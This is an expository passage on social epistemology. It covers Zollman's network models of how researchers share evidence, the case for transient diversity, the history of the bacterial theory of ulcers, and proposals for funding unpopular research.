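Kitcher's researchers know how likely each theory is. The American philosopher Kevin Zollman studied what happens when researchers have to learn this from their own work and from each other. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain his model with a group of doctors. The doctors know how often an old drug works, but not whether a new one is better or worse. The model has four steps:

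1. Each doctor starts with a random credence that the new drug is better.
2. She gives all her patients the new drug if her credence is above 0.5, and the old drug otherwise.
3. She counts how many recover and tells the doctors she is in contact with.
4. Each doctor updates her credence on all the results she has seen, and they start again from step 2.

Only patients on the new drug provide new evidence. If every doctor goes back to the old drug, they stop learning about the new one, like the diner who never returned to the better restaurant.

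Suppose the old drug cures half of patients. The new one really cures 60%, but the doctors know only that it cures either 60% or 40%. Two of them think 60% is more likely, with credences of 0.8 and 0.7, and each gives the new drug to ten patients. By bad luck, only four of the first doctor's patients recover and only three of the second's. If the two doctors share their results, their credences in the 60% rate fall to 0.26 and 0.17. Both then go back to the old drug, and nobody ever discovers that the new one is better.

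If they don't compare results, the second doctor still gives up, but the first has a credence of 0.64. She goes on prescribing the new drug and will probably find out that it works. The other doctors can then learn from her.

Zollman ran many simulations of this kind. In some groups everyone heard from everyone else, while in others the members formed a ring and each heard only from two neighbours. The ring groups took longer to agree but were right more often.

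Stubbornness can have the same effect as limited communication. If the first doctor had started with a credence of 0.99, the shared results would have lowered it only to 0.90 and she would have continued. When Zollman gave his researchers very strong initial opinions, the groups in which everyone shared their results did best.

Combining the two remedies worked badly, because stubborn researchers who heard from only a few others often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a group needs transient diversity, a period in which its members pursue different ideas before they converge on one. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a synthesis of research on group problem-solving, similarly reports that groups do best when one feature encourages exploration and another encourages agreement. For example, people who share widely should be slower to copy whoever is currently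 doing best.

Other kinds of simulation support the general idea. In *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, Pérez Velilla, Werling and Smaldino (2024) argue that anything that keeps a group considering different solutions for longer helps it reach better answers. Members might start with different ideas, copy each other imperfectly, or adopt a colleague's solution only if it is much better than their own, all of which slow agreement. The main exceptions are problems simple enough to solve by trial and error and groups whose members want different things.

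### The bacterial theory of stomach ulcers

Zollman's historical example is the search for the cause of stomach ulcers. Some researchers had suspected bacteria since the nineteenth century, while others blamed stomach acid. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in the stomach in samples from more than 1,000 people, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly.

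According to Zollman, researchers found Palmer's study so convincing that they dropped the bacterial theory for about thirty years, until Marshall and Warren revived it. Zollman suggests that researchers might have found the truth sooner if fewer of them had read Palmer, or if more had stubbornly disbelieved him.

In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) tested this account by searching 162 papers from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of ulcers. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 mentioned acid. Researchers had apparently lost interest in the bacterial theory well before Palmer published.

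Researchers had several reasons to doubt that bacteria caused ulcers. Others had failed to repeat the early experiments linking particular bacteria to ulcers. Surgeons had found that cutting the nerve that controls stomach acid seemed to work, and many doctors blamed stress. Radomski and colleagues add that when a study has many readers, someone is more likely to notice its errors. Palmer had cited an earlier paper which warned that the kind of stain he used was unsuitable.

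Their sample contains only papers in English from one database, so there may have been a livelier debate elsewhere. But the evidence previously offered for Palmer's influence was weaker. Researchers did abandon the right theory too early, but probably not because they communicated too much.

The discovery that bacteria can cause ulcers doesn't clearly show the value of holding on to unproven ideas. Warren first saw the bacteria in a human stomach in 1979, so he and Marshall had new evidence when they argued against their colleagues. The Greek doctor John Lykoudis had held on to the idea earlier. He began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, reportedly with great success, but could not get his results published and was eventually fined. His persistence may have helped his patients, but other researchers learned almost nothing from it.

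Kitcher's better example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could move the continents, but the geologist Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing the theory. But we remember du Toit partly because the theory turned out to be right. To judge how useful such people are, we would also need to know how many spent their careers on theories that were wrong.

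### When sharing less stops helping

In Zollman's simulations, the old option succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Rosenstock and colleagues tried other values and found that the advantage of limited sharing often disappeared. With ten researchers who each observed 1,000 cases per round, the rings were right more often by less than two percentage points when the new option succeeded 51% of the time, and there was no difference at 52.5% and above.

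Larger groups also gained little from sharing less. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, rings were right every time, and groups that shared everything were right 99.12% of the time. But the rings took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the groups that shared everything. If a round lasted a month, the difference would be about 163 years.

If two drugs work 50% and 50.1% of the time, choosing the worse one would also harm only one patient in a thousand. Limiting communication can matter more when researchers have little evidence, like the two doctors with ten patients each. Rosenstock and colleagues found that it had a larger effect in small groups and with small batches of data. They think it would be odd for researchers to share less just when good data are hardest to get. Instead, some researchers could keep testing both options, or all of them could require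 more evidence before settling on one.

This objection applies to limiting communication and mostly doesn't affect the case for transient diversity. Rosenstock and colleagues agree that groups in all these models need transient diversity.

In *The Mix Matters*, Justin, Šešelja and colleagues simulated scientists who shared their opinions as well as their data. When the scientists disagreed, they either stood firm or moved towards each other's opinions. Standing firm worked better if they tested only the theory they thought best. If they also explored other theories, groups whose members compromised did just as well. A group therefore needs people who keep testing an unpopular idea, but those people don't have to overrate its chances.

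### Ways to keep ideas alive

The philosophers Jingyi Wu and Cailin O'Connor have reviewed the proposed ways of encouraging transient diversity and asked which ones scientists could use in practice. They advise against a general policy of limiting communication, because it would slow progress on easy problems for no benefit and might lead a group to split permanently into camps.

They do see a use for temporary isolation. The four teams that made images of a black hole for the Event Horizon Telescope project worked separately before comparing their results, so a mistake by one team could not influence the others. But the teams were using different methods to check the same result, not holding on to rival theories.

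In some models, a mild bias towards evidence that supports one's own view helps the group, because people drop their theories more slowly. But a stronger bias splits the group. Wu and O'Connor also doubt that many scientists would knowingly choose to reason badly.

Wu and O'Connor prefer to rely on funders, who could spend most of their money on the most promising theories and less on the others. When experts disagree about which theories are promising, funders could choose among the good proposals by lottery. In the four-researcher example, a funder could pay one person to work on B, and nobody would need to be stubborn or mistaken about its chances. They also want companies to share more of their research, and they want to promote the work of researchers whose results others tend to overlook.

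Public funders can influence only part of research, since businesses pay for about 72% of research and development in the United States. Some laboratories also have expensive equipment that they can't easily use to study a different theory. Wu and O'Connor suggest giving long-term grants to laboratories that already work on unpopular ideas.

### Models with different standards and several theories

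In most of these models, researchers with the same evidence would agree on which option is better. *Can Scientific Communities Benefit from a Diversity of Standards?* (Michelini and Osorio, 2025) drops that assumption. Among early photosynthesis researchers, for example, Justus von Liebig wanted to improve crops, while Adolf Baeyer wanted to explain the role of formaldehyde, so they could reasonably judge the same theory differently.

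In Michelini and Osorio's simulations, each researcher's approach is a combination of parts. She can change one part at a time or adopt an approach that someone else has found. When members had different standards, groups did best if everyone constantly shared every approach they had tried, even those they thought worthless, because one researcher may need an approach that another rejects. Under some conditions, groups whose members had moderately different standards did better than groups whose members all had the same standards.

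Michelini and Osorio measure success by how much each researcher likes the approach she ends up with. That makes sense if the researchers' standards are all legitimate, but it doesn't measure whether a group with diverse standards is more likely to reach the truth when only one theory can be right.

Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, let each simulated researcher assign probabilities to several theories at once. Their example is again phlogiston against oxygen. Eight researchers observed how much gas a burning substance took up, and eight observed how its weight changed. When the researchers shared only what they expected under each theory, the gas observers came to favour phlogiston and the weight observers came to favour oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour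 oxygen.

These researchers resemble Chamberlin's ideal investigator, who develops several hypotheses at once. If real researchers could do the same, a field would depend less on stubborn individuals to preserve alternative theories. But sharing support helped here because the weight observers had good evidence for the right theory. If their evidence had by bad luck favored the wrong one, they would presumably have misled the gas observers too, as in Zollman's model.

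### What one person can take from this

A researcher can use these results to justify working on an unlikely theory, but only if she knows what her colleagues are doing. If each of the four researchers in the first example decided to be the one dissenter, all four would work on B and their chance of success would fall to 0.19. If three people are already working on A and one on B, a fifth researcher would add 0.05 to the chance of success whichever theory she chose.

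A group gains from a researcher who holds on to an unproven idea only if she publishes her results, including her failures, and her colleagues take them seriously. Someone who sticks to an unproven diet for years helps nobody else if she keeps no records. Most private commitments go unrecorded in the same way, so people can't defend them on the grounds that they benefit the group.

Even when the group gains, the person who takes the risk may lose. The lone researcher on B will fail nine times out of ten, and she may lose her job while the others share the credit for A. Wu and O'Connor think a field that wants people to take such risks should compensate them. It could, for example, offer longer contracts or reward careful work that rules a theory out.

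In medicine, patients bear much of the harm from acting on unproven ideas. The doctor described earlier wants to try a treatment because nobody else is studying it. If she expects it to cure 40% of patients instead of 50%, she should expect about ten fewer recoveries for every 100 people she gives it to. Doctors therefore normally run a trial only when there is real uncertainty about which treatment is better, a condition called equipoise. Wu and O'Connor suggest that when experts disagree, different researchers can each test the treatment they prefer. If hardly anyone thinks a treatment is promising, it may be wrong to test it on patients, however useful the results might be.

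### Testing the models

Nearly all the evidence in this section comes from simulations, but a few experiments with people have had mixed results. In 2008 Winter Mason, Andy Jones and Robert Goldstone had groups search for high-scoring answers. Well-connected groups did best on simple problems, but less connected ones seemed to do better on harder ones. In 2016 Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd had people combine ingredients into better and better medicines in a game. Groups with only occasional contact could outperform fully connected ones. But in a 2012 experiment by Mason and Duncan Watts, well-connected groups did better even on a problem designed to favour less connected ones.

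These games last minutes or hours, and players have no careers to protect. To test the models on real science, historians could collect past disputes without first checking which side turned out to be right. They could then search the papers from each year, as Radomski and colleagues did for ulcers, to count how many researchers worked on each theory and how often the two sides cited each other. If the models are right, fields where a minority kept working on the unpopular theory for longer should have made fewer lasting mistakes. Historians would also need to measure how much longer those fields took to settle the questions they got right.

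Funders could provide stronger evidence by choosing at random among proposals of similar quality. Researchers could then track the unpopular proposals for ten or twenty years, comparing those that were funded with those that were not. They should record the discoveries, the failed projects, what happened to the people who worked on them, and whether anyone else used the results.
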